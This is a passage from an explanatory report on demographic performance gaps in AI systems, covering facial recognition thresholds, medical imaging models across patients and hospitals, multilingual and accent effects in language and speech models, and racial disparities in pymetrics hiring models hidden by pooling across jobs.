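Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 reduced the gap in FPIR between Black and White subjects from 39 percentage points to 5.5, but increased the ratio from 4.4 to about 140. Almost all the false positives among Black subjects at 0.80 came from women, whose FPIR was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men.

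At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives but missed more people, and it missed Black men most often. It found 83% of Black men, 90% of Black women and 99% of Asian men. The difference between Black men and Black women was not quite statistically significant, but the differences between the three ethnic groups were. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise on these photographs, since false positives were rare and the software found almost the same share of Black and White subjects.

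The results for age differ from NIST's, which showed more false positives among older people. At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR was 0.1% for people aged 42 to 76 and 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29. The reference set may account for some of the difference, because three quarters of its photographs showed people aged about 40 or under, leaving fewer people with whom the software could confuse an older person.

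Police chiefs later raised the threshold and then lowered it again. Cognitec responded to the findings by saying that the version tested, 5.5, was outdated. That may be a fair defence of its newer products, but the police were using version 5.5.

### Who bears a false match

When police search a database to identify an unknown person in a crime scene photograph, a false match mainly affects someone else in the database. That person joins the list of candidates and may become a suspect.

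When an officer photographs somebody in the street and searches for them straight away, the risk falls instead on the person photographed. A false match could lead the officer to take further action against them, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). NIST's guide warns that a false match from a live camera could get an innocent visitor thrown out of a stadium or pharmacy, or even detained.

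Who the police search for also affects who is wrongly matched, because most false matches are with someone of the same sex and ethnicity. Using the Cognitec results at a threshold of 0.70, the National Physical Laboratory calculated who would be the top candidate in searches for people who weren't in the reference set. If police searched equally often for each of the six groups, Black women would make up 37% of these wrong candidates and White men 4%. If searches followed arrest numbers in England and Wales, Black women would make up 9% and White men 29%.

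The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias. That is true of the total number of false matches in each group, but the bias remains. Black women accounted for 1% of the arrests in the calculation, and their share of the wrong candidates would be about nine times as large. White men accounted for 69% of the arrests but 29% of the wrong candidates. These figures are for a balanced reference set, and the results for the real police database could be quite different.

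Removing the threshold would make the groups more equal. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women would make up 20% of the top candidates and White men 13%. But every search for someone who wasn't in the database would then return innocent people, compared with about a third of such searches at a threshold of 0.70.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office intends to use an algorithm from the French company Idemia for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same photographs. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest score for a wrong one was 3,051, so at any threshold between them the algorithm made no errors for any group (a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0%).

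The laboratory also tried thresholds outside this range to see which groups the errors would affect first. The table compares the two algorithms at settings where their overall error rates were similar.

| | FPIR: Cognitec (threshold 0.80) | FPIR: Idemia (threshold 2,212) | TPIR: Cognitec (threshold 0.90) | TPIR: Idemia (threshold 8,640) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
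| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% | 90.1% | 82.0% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% | 92.1% | 87.4% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% | 90.5% | 92.0% |

Idemia's false positives were spread much more evenly, and the differences between groups at this threshold were not statistically significant. However, at a threshold of 8,640 it found 97% of Asian men but only 82% of Black women, a gap about as large as Cognitec's widest. So Idemia's scores also differ between groups. The algorithm can still perform equally well for every group because, on these photographs, its scores for correct and wrong matches are far enough apart for a threshold to separate them completely.

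How much better Idemia looks depends on the measure. The ratio of the highest to the lowest FPIR is 4.8 for Idemia but undefined for Cognitec, which had no false positives for White men. NIST also divides the highest rate by the average across groups. For the six groups in the table, that gives 3.2 for Cognitec and 1.8 for Idemia, which makes the difference look modest. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes four of the other ways researchers have proposed to reduce such results to a single number.

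In 2022, Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reported Idemia's claim that an earlier algorithm had almost identical false match rates across groups in NIST's tests. The British results are consistent with that claim for false positives, but they come from clear, well-focused photographs.

Images from security cameras are often much worse. In Cuellar and colleagues' experiment with artificial faces, poor images mostly caused misses. Grother warns that very small images can also cause false positives, and shows one of 32 by 24 pixels that received a high score when the system compared it with a photograph of someone else. Poor images could therefore narrow Idemia's range of error-free thresholds from both sides, and a much larger database would make it more likely that some stranger receives a high score.

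## How does medical AI vary between patients and hospitals?

The accuracy of a medical model can depend on the patient's demographic group, the form the disease takes and the hospital that made the scan. None of these always matters most. One breast-screening model works about equally well for women of different races but misses nearly half of one kind of cancer. Another program, which outlines skin lesions, does much worse on dark skin. In a review of 171 studies, models beat clinicians in the country or city where developers had built them, but not elsewhere.

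### A breast-screening model that varies more by cancer than by race

Digital breast tomosynthesis is a type of mammography that builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast. Lunit, a South Korean company, sells a model that looks for cancer in these pictures. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it in 2023, and 44 sites in 16 countries use it. In *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model for Breast Cancer*, Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025) tested the model on past exams from four hospitals in the Emory network in Atlanta. The final version of the study, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, covers 167,860 exams, including 1,368 in which radiologists had found a cancer. The model had an AUC of 0.91 and a sensitivity of 73%.

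The table gives more detailed results from the 2025 version, which covered 163,449 exams and the same number of cancers.

| Subgroup | Cancers | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 653 | 71% (67–74) | 7% | 0.91 |
| White women | 619 | 77% (73–80) | 7% | 0.92 |
| Asian women | 61 | 69% (57–81) | 8% | 0.88 |
| Hispanic women | 27 | 70% (52–87) | 7% | 0.87 |
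| Under 50 | 182 | 71% (64–77) | 5% | 0.93 |
| 75 and over | 188 | 81% (76–87) | 12% | 0.91 |
| Invasive cancers | 914 | 83% (80–85) | 7% | 0.94 |
| In-situ cancers | 454 | 55% (50–60) | 7% | 0.85 |
| Exams with a mass | 236 | 85% (80–89) | 13% | 0.93 |
| Exams with calcifications | 627 | 66% (62–69) | 18% | 0.80 |

The largest differences are between kinds of cancer. In-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue, often show up only as tiny specks of calcium. DBT is relatively poor at showing these specks, perhaps because each one appears in only a few of the slices that make up the picture. Brown-Mulry and colleagues therefore suggest that the imaging technique is partly responsible for the model's weakness on in-situ cancers. The radiologists also had an ordinary mammogram of each woman, so they may have seen some specks that were invisible in the pictures the model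 received. In-situ cancers are usually less urgent than invasive ones, but 44% of the cancers the model missed were invasive.

Dense breast tissue, which can hide a tumour, also made the model less accurate. In the final version of the study, the model's sensitivity was 63% for women with dense tissue.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference by race, ethnicity or age. That fits the AUCs, but results varied more between groups at the threshold in use. The model caught 71% of cancers in Black women and 77% in White women. A simple test on these rounded figures suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large only 1% or 2% of the time, although a few such gaps are expected in a study with this many comparisons. Differences in cancer type could explain the gap only if the in-situ share of cancers were about 21 percentage points higher in Black women than in White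 women. The difference by age was clearer, with more than twice as many false alarms per healthy woman among those aged 75 and over as among those under 50.

The AUC differed only slightly between Black and White women, even though only 4% of the patients in the model's training data were Black, compared with 46% of the exams at Emory. A model can therefore work nearly as well for a group that is scarce in its training data.

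The study could hide differences between groups because it measured sensitivity only on cancers that radiologists had already found. A group whose cancers radiologists often miss could look better served than it is. Another 105 women had a clear screening exam but received a cancer diagnosis within a year, and the model flagged 31% of those exams. Lunit's involvement could also hide differences, since it helped to pay for the study and employs three of its authors, though the published results are unflattering to its product.

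### Similar gains for every group in daily use

The Emory study tested a model by itself. In practice, a radiologist usually makes the decision and could correct the model's errors or add to them.

*Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) studied a different product, made by the American company DeepHealth, at 109 sites in four states. The software marked suspicious areas for the radiologist. If it rated an exam as high-risk and the radiologist had not called the woman back, a second specialist reviewed the exam. The researchers compared 208,891 exams under this system with 370,692 from the months before it began.

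Radiologists found 5.6 cancers per 1,000 exams with the system, up 21.6% from 4.6 before. The increase was 20.4% for Black women and 21.8% for both Hispanic and White women. It was slightly larger for women with dense breasts, for whom the Lunit model performed worse, than for other women (22.7% against 21.0%).

The increase in recalls was less equal across groups: for every extra cancer found, radiologists called back about 4 more White women, 6 or 7 more Black women and 14 more Hispanic women. Cancer was rarer among the Hispanic women, which explains part of the difference, but their recall rate also rose by twice as many percentage points as White women's. The figures for recalls per extra cancer are uncertain because each divides one small change by another. After adjusting for age, breast density and the radiologist, Louis and colleagues found no significant difference between racial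 groups in the system's effect.

This is good evidence that the system did not widen racial gaps in detection. However, the researchers did not assign women to the two methods at random, so other changes between 2021 and 2022 may have contributed to the increase. They also could not count the cancers missed in each group. Most of the researchers work for DeepHealth.

### Skin lesions on light and dark skin

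Skin colour directly affects what a camera records, so performance gaps might be larger in dermatology. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reports that Benčević and colleagues tested a neural network that outlines skin lesions. The network scored 0.904 on light skin, 0.878 on medium skin and 0.744 on dark skin.

These figures are Dice scores, which measure how well two outlines overlap. To calculate one, a tester doubles the area inside both the program's outline and the reference outline, then divides by the sum of the two outlines' areas. A perfect match scores 1, and outlines that don't overlap score 0. If each outline encloses 1,000 pixels, a score of 0.904 means that they share 904. A score of 0.744 means that they share 744, so the program has left out 256 pixels of the lesion and included 256 pixels of healthy skin.

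That large gap is in the quality of the outlines, not in the diagnoses. Doctors and other programs may use the outline to judge a lesion's size, shape and border, so a poor one could mislead them. How often it would change the diagnosis depends on which part of the lesion the outline leaves out.

The photographs came from four collections. If dark skin was more common in some than in others, differences in cameras or lighting could explain part of the gap. A brown lesion also stands out less against brown skin, so adding more photographs of dark skin to the training data may not close the gap completely.

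### Moving a model to another hospital

Moving a model to a new setting can also make it perform worse. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) collected 171 studies of models that had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use, and compared the models' accuracy with that of human practitioners who had judged the same cases.

| Where the test took place | AI | Clinicians |
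|---|---|---|
| Same country or city as development | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% |

At their home hospitals, the models were clearly better than the clinicians. Elsewhere they were slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.45). The clinicians did about equally well in both sets of studies, so harder cases probably don't explain why the models did so much worse elsewhere. But the two rows describe different models and different diseases, so no single model necessarily lost 8.8 percentage points when used elsewhere.

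In lower-middle-income countries, the models were right 76.7% of the time and the clinicians 82.2%. This difference was not significant either, but only about eight groups of patients came from such countries, too few to show that the models were as good. Chen and colleagues are therefore generous in describing the models as matching clinicians in groups that appear less often in the data. Their search ended in January 2024, so it missed newer models, which may perform more consistently across populations.

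Testing the same model at its own hospital and then at another measures the loss in performance more directly. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) includes six studies of CT or MRI scans that did this. Testing a model on data from a site or population not used to develop it is called external validation.

| What the model looked for | Internal data | External data |
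|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 or influenza, chest CT | AUC 0.91, sensitivity 87.9%, specificity 87.2% | AUC 0.90, sensitivity 83.4%, specificity 91.2% |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | AUC 0.95, sensitivity 96%, specificity 68% | AUC 0.91, sensitivity 95%, specificity 67% |
| Cancer, MRI | AUC 0.92, sensitivity 79.5%, specificity 91% | AUC 0.88, sensitivity 74.3%, specificity 92.8% |
| Multiple sclerosis, brain MRI | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.93 |
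| Cancer in the bones, CT | Accuracy 92.3% | Accuracy 91.1% |
| Broken neck bones, CT | Sensitivity 85%, specificity 94% | Sensitivity 86%, specificity 70% |

All six models did worse on at least one measure, and the median fall in AUC was about 0.03. A few measures improved and most of the losses were small, but the neck fracture model's specificity fell from 94% to 70%, which raised false alarms from 6 to 30 per 100 patients without fractures. The outside patients were older people with injuries, and Suleman and colleagues suggest that changes in the ageing spine or poorer scans caused the drop. The study included only 50 patients without fractures, but if the 70% comes from them, the true figure is probably between 56% and 81%, which is still below 94%.

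Six studies are too few to show how much performance a typical model loses, and the review contains some errors. For example, it describes the third study in the table both as using scans of the nose and throat and as looking for prostate cancer. Suleman and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 86 algorithms, in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. Small losses therefore seem normal, and large ones are common enough that a hospital should check for them.

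### What changes from one hospital to the next

**Equipment and settings.** Hospitals buy different scanners and set them up differently. Raikhelkar, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction*, trained a model to recognise a weakly pumping heart on chest CT scans from Columbia University's medical centre, then tested it at Weill Cornell's, also in New York. X-ray tube voltage affects how bright different tissues look, and it averaged 120 kilovolts at Columbia and 103 at Weill Cornell. Slices were also a little thinner at Weill Cornell.

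Recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs) also differ. Some sources take 360 measurements a second and others 10,000, according to Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hospitals may store the signals from a patient's electrodes in different orders or file formats. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz consider automatic conversion to a common format essential, because without it a model can fail badly on recordings from an unfamiliar machine. But conversion may remove fine details when it reduces every recording to 200 or 250 measurements a second.

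**Staining.** Pathologists dye thin slices of tissue to make the cells visible under a microscope. The colour depends on the chemicals, how long the tissue sits in them and the scanner that photographs the slide, so the same tumour can look pink from one laboratory and purple from another. If most of the cancers in the training data came from one laboratory, a model may learn to treat that laboratory's colour as a sign of cancer.

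**Case mix.** Hospitals treat different forms and stages of the same disease, so moving a model to a new hospital often changes the mix of cases (a subpopulation shift). A third of the cancers in the Emory study were in situ. If the Lunit model's sensitivity for each type of cancer stayed the same, it would catch 80% of all cancers at a hospital where a tenth were in situ and 69% at one where half were in situ.

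**Disease frequency.** When a disease is rarer, a larger share of the patients a model flags don't have it. In the test behind the Lunit model's FDA clearance, where the published figures imply that about half of the exams showed cancer, 84% of flagged exams did. At Emory, where fewer than 1 exam in 100 showed cancer, only 8% of flagged exams did. That figure would have been about 4% if the model had kept its sensitivity and specificity from the FDA test.

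**Record-keeping.** Hospitals define diagnoses differently and lose track of different patients. Researchers at Emory had to leave out 19% of the exams the model had read, many because the records were incomplete or the woman had no follow-up. If the women who went elsewhere differed from those who stayed, the results would not represent everyone screened. Testers also use hospital records as the reference answers. If one hospital counts mild eye damage as a disease and another doesn't, a model will appear to make more mistakes at one of them even if it gives the same answer for the same eye.

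Some losses are easier to repair because changing the model's threshold can reduce them. The Lunit model's AUC was almost the same at Emory (0.91) as in the FDA test (0.93), but its sensitivity was 13 percentage points lower and its specificity 9 points higher. This can happen when a model gives everyone lower scores at a new hospital, so fewer patients reach the threshold. In that case, lowering the threshold would recover much of the sensitivity but cause more false alarms. The COVID-19 model in the table above had a milder version of this pattern.

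### Are demographic or technical differences larger?

Gaps between hospitals are not consistently larger or smaller than gaps between patient groups. AUC fell by 0.024 between the two New York hospitals (from 0.786 to 0.762), about half the gap between men (0.882) and women (0.837) that AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, reports for models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. But nearly 25% of the 86 algorithms in the review lost 0.10 or more, so moving to another hospital is the greater risk for some models. A demographic difference produced a very large gap in outlining skin lesions.

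*FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of difference in the same models. It tested general-purpose and medical models on ten public collections of photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It scored each type of model on how much its results varied by age and sex, by image quality and between collections, with higher scores for less variation. General image models scored 0.90 for age and sex, 0.89 for image quality and 0.65 for consistency between collections. Medical models that can also process text scored 0.94, 0.97 and 0.57. Every type of model scored lowest on consistency between collections.

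This suggests that where a photograph comes from matters more than the patient's age or sex, but the comparison is uneven. Only three of the collections had suitable data on age and sex, and only two had data on image quality. Results also tend to vary more across many collections than between two sexes, because there are more groups to compare. The collections differ in their patients, their cameras and how doctors defined disease. Models trained specially on eye images fell furthest behind general ones in the only collection taken with mobile phones, but Restrepo and colleagues warn against blaming the phones alone, because the patients and diagnoses were different too.

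The same difficulty affects most comparisons between hospitals. At Weill Cornell, 63% of the scans were of people aged 65 or over, compared with 55% at Columbia, so either the older patients or the different scanner settings could have caused the small loss in performance. The neck-fracture model was also tested on new scans and older patients at the same time. Chen and colleagues inferred patients' race from their country when a study didn't report it, so their racial comparison is partly a comparison of countries.

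A difference between hospitals can also look like a difference between races. Suppose a model catches 90% of cases at one hospital and 70% at another, whatever the patient's race. If 80% of the White patients with the disease go to the first hospital and 80% of the Black patients with it go to the second, the model will catch 86% of cases among White patients and 74% among Black patients. Black patients do get worse results, but retraining the model on data from more Black patients at the first hospital would not help them. The second hospital may need a different threshold, better scanners or a model trained on its own images.

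To separate the two causes, a tester can compare groups who had the same scans at the same hospital. The Emory study came close to this, since 99.8% of its exams came from Hologic scanners. Different scanner brands therefore cannot explain the gap between Black and White women, but the study also provides little evidence of how the model would perform on another brand. A tester can also hold the patients constant, ideally by scanning the same people on two machines. Even then, skin colour and lighting are hard to separate, because a dark lesion on dark skin may be visible under one lamp but not another.

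### Few models have had an outside test

Most published models have never been tested on data from another hospital. Suleman and colleagues screened 318 papers and rejected 211 because they had no external validation, even though the team had searched for papers that mentioned it or used several centres. Of the 28 papers they read in full, another 11 had none. All six remaining studies used existing scans, so none tested a model in daily use. Fahad and colleagues found a similar pattern in 24 studies of medical imaging. Several models were more than 90% accurate, but mostly on data from the same source as their training data.

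Differences between patients get even less attention. Only three of those 24 studies measured gaps between groups or tried to reduce them. Chen and colleagues began with 510 studies of models in clinical use and discarded 339 because they gave too little information about the patients or the results. Shannon Walston led a 2026 review of how makers of commercial radiology AI report results for demographic groups, and called the problem "systemic" in an announcement from Osaka Metropolitan University (2026).

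*AI in Medicine*, published by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany in September 2026, drew attention to missing data on women. In an interview with the institute's magazine, *lookKIT*, researcher Dana Mahr described a review of 31 studies on "digital twins", computer models of individual patients that doctors could use to try out treatments. More than a third of the studies never mentioned sex or gender, and only two built it into their design. These failures of reporting and design don't show how much less accurate the twins are for women. Mahr's colleague Nora Weinberger warned that an algorithm that has learned men's symptoms may miss heart attacks in women who feel sick and exhausted.

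*Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging* (Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez, 2025) reports that most studies of performance gaps examine sex, race and sometimes age, and that most of the literature is about chest X-rays. A study limited to those traits would have missed the Lunit model's greatest weakness, its performance on one type of cancer.

Evidence is also scarcest for the places most likely to differ from those where the models were developed. Of the patient groups with a known location in Chen and colleagues' review, 29% came from China, 19% from the United States, and none from a low-income country.

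## How do language, speech, hiring and driver-monitoring systems vary between users?

Language models answer the same exam questions less accurately in some languages than in others, and speech models may give less helpful answers when the same words are spoken in a different accent. In one audit of drowsiness detectors, every model scored at least 27 points lower out of 100 for the worst-served ethnic group than for the best-served. Hiring software fell short of a US guideline on discrimination for Black applicants in about one job in ten, even though it seemed to treat racial groups almost equally overall.

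Researchers study such differences in two main ways. In a controlled test, they keep the content the same and change one trait, such as a speaker's accent or the name on a résumé. With field data, they look at what a system did with real users, who differ in many ways at once. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same kind of system, most clearly in hiring.

### The same questions in 29 languages

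*MMLU-ProX* (2025) is a controlled test of language that translates a difficult English exam for language models into 28 other languages, including French, Japanese, Wolof and Yoruba. A translation program produced the first version, which other models checked and experts reviewed. Each language has 11,829 questions with up to ten possible answers, so a model that guessed would score about 10%. One of the Zulu questions is about how younger workers compare with older ones in training at work.

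When a model answers the same questions in English and Zulu, a lower score in Zulu can't be due to harder questions. A bad translation could still lower the score, because a tester would count the translator's mistake as the model's.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026), a paper on predicting language models' performance, uses only the languages it describes as the hardest in the set: Zulu, Swahili, Telugu, Wolof and Yoruba. Four are African. The fifth, Telugu, has more than 80 million speakers in India, so a language can be hard for a model even if many people speak it.

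A low score may mean that a model reasons badly in a language or that it never learned the relevant facts in it. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) tries to isolate reasoning by using only the mathematics, physics, chemistry, computer science and engineering questions from a shorter version of the test, which has 658 questions per language. With 658 questions, chance alone can move a score of 50% by almost 4 points in either direction, and using only five subjects leaves fewer questions and makes the result less certain. Small differences between languages on the short version are therefore weak evidence of a real gap.

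It is unclear how far the 2026 models have narrowed these gaps, and the answer will depend partly on whether researchers compare the difference in scores or the ratio of error rates. If a model's scores rose from 80% to 95% in English and from 50% to 80% in Zulu, the gap would halve to 15 points, but the model would go from making 2.5 times as many mistakes in Zulu as in English to making four times as many.

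Translated exams also leave out many of the ways people write. For example, a good score on an exam in standard Hindi would not have predicted how badly Qwen3Guard detects hateful sentences in Hindi typed in Latin letters.

### The same words in different voices

According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), major older speech-to-text systems made far more errors for Black speakers than for White speakers. Some companies use speech-to-text transcripts to score job interviews, and schools use the software in reading tests, so a transcription error can affect a decision about the speaker.

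Such errors could come from the software or from unclear speech. Comparing the software with human listeners can show which, and *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* does this with human experts. If people can understand a speaker whom the software gets wrong, unclear speech isn't the cause. One of the study's three sets of recordings has only 12 speakers from four accent groups, too few to rank the accents reliably.

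Newer models can answer spoken questions directly, so an accent can affect the answer as well as the transcript. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared models' answers to speech in six accents. With LFM2-Audio, answers to the Southern British voice scored highest for helpfulness, 0.59 points above answers to the Eastern European voice, which scored lowest. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring accents was only 0.14 points for Qwen3-Omni, which gave the best answers overall. Combining the models' results made the effect of accent harder to see.

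In head-to-head comparisons, answers to the Eastern European voice were rated worse than answers to every other accent. The models were no ruder to that speaker, but their advice was less useful. This difference is probably small, because it didn't appear under a second scoring method. When an AI judge picked the best and worst answers from 238 groups, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

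*VIBE* (2026) found a more consistent pattern in two collections of recordings of real speakers. In one, everyone reads the same paragraph, while in the other, 24 people read a larger and more varied set of sentences. The test measures how much the mix of a model's answers changes with the speaker's accent, with higher scores meaning more change.

In both collections, accents mattered most when the model gave advice and least when it reviewed a job candidate. The average scores in the second collection were 8.25 and 1.97 respectively, so a company that tested a model only on candidate reviews would see about a quarter of the effect seen with advice questions. The models also ranked similarly in both collections (a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 is an identical order). Since the two collections have different speakers, accents and sentences, this is good evidence that some models are consistently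 more sensitive to accents than others.

A system's design also affects how much an accent matters. Some translation systems turn speech into text and then translate the text, so the second step relies on the transcript, including any mistakes in it. Others translate directly from the sound. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) compared British and Nigerian accents in translation from English into Nigerian languages. The best two-step systems generally did better with British accents, while accent affected the direct systems much less. Yoruba was an exception, with noticeably worse translations when the speaker had a British accent, so which accent works better may depend on the target language.

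Accuracy gaps between groups appear to be larger for speech than for vision, even within one model. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that accept text, images, audio and video. The models were generally more accurate on images and video, and their accuracy varied less between groups. On audio, accuracy differed greatly by age, gender and language, and the models often gave the same few answers regardless of the speaker. Repeating the same answers can produce a very large gap by itself. For example, a model that labelled every speaker a young adult would be right about every young adult and wrong about everyone else, even if it had learned nothing about how people of different ages sound.

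Public rankings of speech software have begun to cover more accents. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, Mo and colleagues, November 2026) announced two additions to a widely used ranking that already had private recordings of scripted and conversational speech in five accents. Developers can't train on private recordings, so a good score on them is more likely to carry over to new speakers.

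### The same résumé under different names

Controlled tests of hiring usually change the name on a résumé. In one test at the University of Washington, three language models ranked résumés and favoured names associated with White people 85% of the time. They favoured names associated with women 11% of the time, and never ranked a Black man's name above a White man's.

Later experiments had the opposite result. Researchers changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts, and the models rated women and people of colour more favourably than White men, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine.

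Both results could be correct, because the studies tested different models on different tasks, and developers may have changed how newer models respond to names. So an employer can't assume that a result for one model, or even one version of a model, applies to another.

People can't be relied on to correct a biased recommendation either. In another University of Washington experiment, 528 participants chose between candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Their choices showed little bias without suggestions, but when the system favoured one race, participants tended to favour it too.

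### How pooling jobs can hide a gap

There is much less evidence on what happens to real applicants. The largest study of this kind, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company pymetrics screened all the applications.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games, which measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its own database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. Employers received about 2,400 applications per position, so they were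 unlikely to review the rejected ones.

US regulators compare groups of job applicants using an impact ratio, which is a group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. Under the four-fifths rule, they may investigate when the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant.

Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions and found that the models had recommended 58.3% of applications from White people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest impact ratio was 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which would not prompt an investigation. Researchers at pymetrics had pooled the data in an earlier study and also found nothing that would prompt one.

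Pooling can hide even a large gap, as an invented example with two jobs shows.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 0.67 for White applicants |
| Finance job | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.67 for Black applicants |
| Both jobs | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

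Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the two gaps cancel, so the pooled figures look equal even though Black applicants are still at a disadvantage in finance. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, which some of the study's researchers wrote to summarize it, also uses warehouse and finance jobs to explain the problem.

Pooling results across jobs can mislead even if both jobs favour the same group. Suppose the warehouse job accepts 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants, and the finance job accepts 40% of White applicants and 28% of Black applicants. If three quarters of Black applicants but only one quarter of White applicants apply for the warehouse job, the pooled rates are 52% for Black applicants and 50% for White applicants. Black applicants appear to do slightly better because a larger share of them applied for the job that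 was easier to get.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race. After correcting for the number of tests, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people, respectively. Both figures are shares of applications, although Stanford HAI's summary reports them as shares of applicants. A higher share of Black applicants, 31%, applied to at least one such position.

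If the models for those positions had recommended every racial group at the rate of the most-selected one, they would have recommended 29,320 more Asian applications and 11,513 more Black applications. The Asian shortfall is larger because pymetrics received many more applications from Asian people. It is about 25 recommendations per 100 Asian applications to the affected positions, but less than 4 per 100 across all of the roughly 782,000 Asian applications.

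This dilution probably explains more of the missing gap than cancellation does, because only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against White applicants, leaving few large gaps in the other direction. Grouping jobs by occupation didn't reveal much of the gap either. The impact ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those figures come from ten positions or fewer.

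The estimate of 29,320 could be too high or too low. The most-selected group at a position may lead partly by luck, which would make the other groups' shortfalls look larger. But 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the study, and the count leaves out any gaps that affected them. Bommasani and colleagues expect the true total to be higher. The data also end in 2022, and a system based on games may behave differently from one that reads résumés.

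Auditors could easily repeat the mistake of pooling data. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, and the official example calculation appears to merge data from different jobs and employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure each position separately.

### People whom every model turns down

Some applicants did badly wherever they applied, whatever their race. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each application had independently had a 41.8% chance of rejection, only about 3% would have got none (0.418⁴). Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation.

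The likely reason is that the models scored each applicant on the same game results. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results for later applications. At least 42 of its models also served more than one employer, so a person could apply to two companies and receive the same score from both.

To find out whether these people were simply unsuited to the work, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. Each of the 939 people with results was recommended by at least 52 of the models, so nobody was unsuitable for everything. Because people don't apply for every job, the researchers also simulated applications to a more realistic range. In that simulation, an applicant had to apply for 25 positions before the chance of being rejected from all of them fell below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent,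 ten would have been enough.

A disaggregated evaluation by race or sex would miss this problem, because the people affected may have no recorded trait in common.

### What controlled tests and field data can each show

A name-swap test would have found no bias in pymetrics' models. The models received only data from the games, so changing a name from Emily to Lakisha would not have changed any score. Yet the field data show large racial gaps at some positions. A controlled test can detect bias only through the trait the tester changes, and a model may treat groups differently because of other traits that differ between them.

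Field data, by contrast, show how many people a system turned down but not why. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted success at work, so they can't tell whether another model could have served the employers as well with smaller gaps. Unequal selection doesn't by itself prove that a model is at fault. The researchers also don't know how employers used the recommendations or whom they finally hired.

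Controlled tests are much better at finding a cause. If a tester changes only the name and the ranking changes, the name made the difference, although a name can suggest a person's age or class as well as their race. Such a test cannot show how many people are affected, because that also depends on which model employers use, what instructions they give it and who applies.

Some studies combine controlled qualifications with real employers' responses by sending out invented applications. In the largest, Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 applications to 108 big American companies. The study found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, according to Bommasani and colleagues. This is good evidence of discrimination in practice, but it can't show whether a person or a program made each decision. The method is also hard to use when applicants have to play 12 games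 as part of the assessment.

Bommasani and colleagues also used those data to check their finding about repeated rejection. The invented applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as they would be if employers had decided independently (P = 0.69). This supports the idea that sharing a supplier causes the extra rejections at pymetrics. But the comparison is rough, because the researchers had to treat similar résumés as one person, and real applicants differ in ability more than invented ones with matching qualifications.

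### Drowsy drivers

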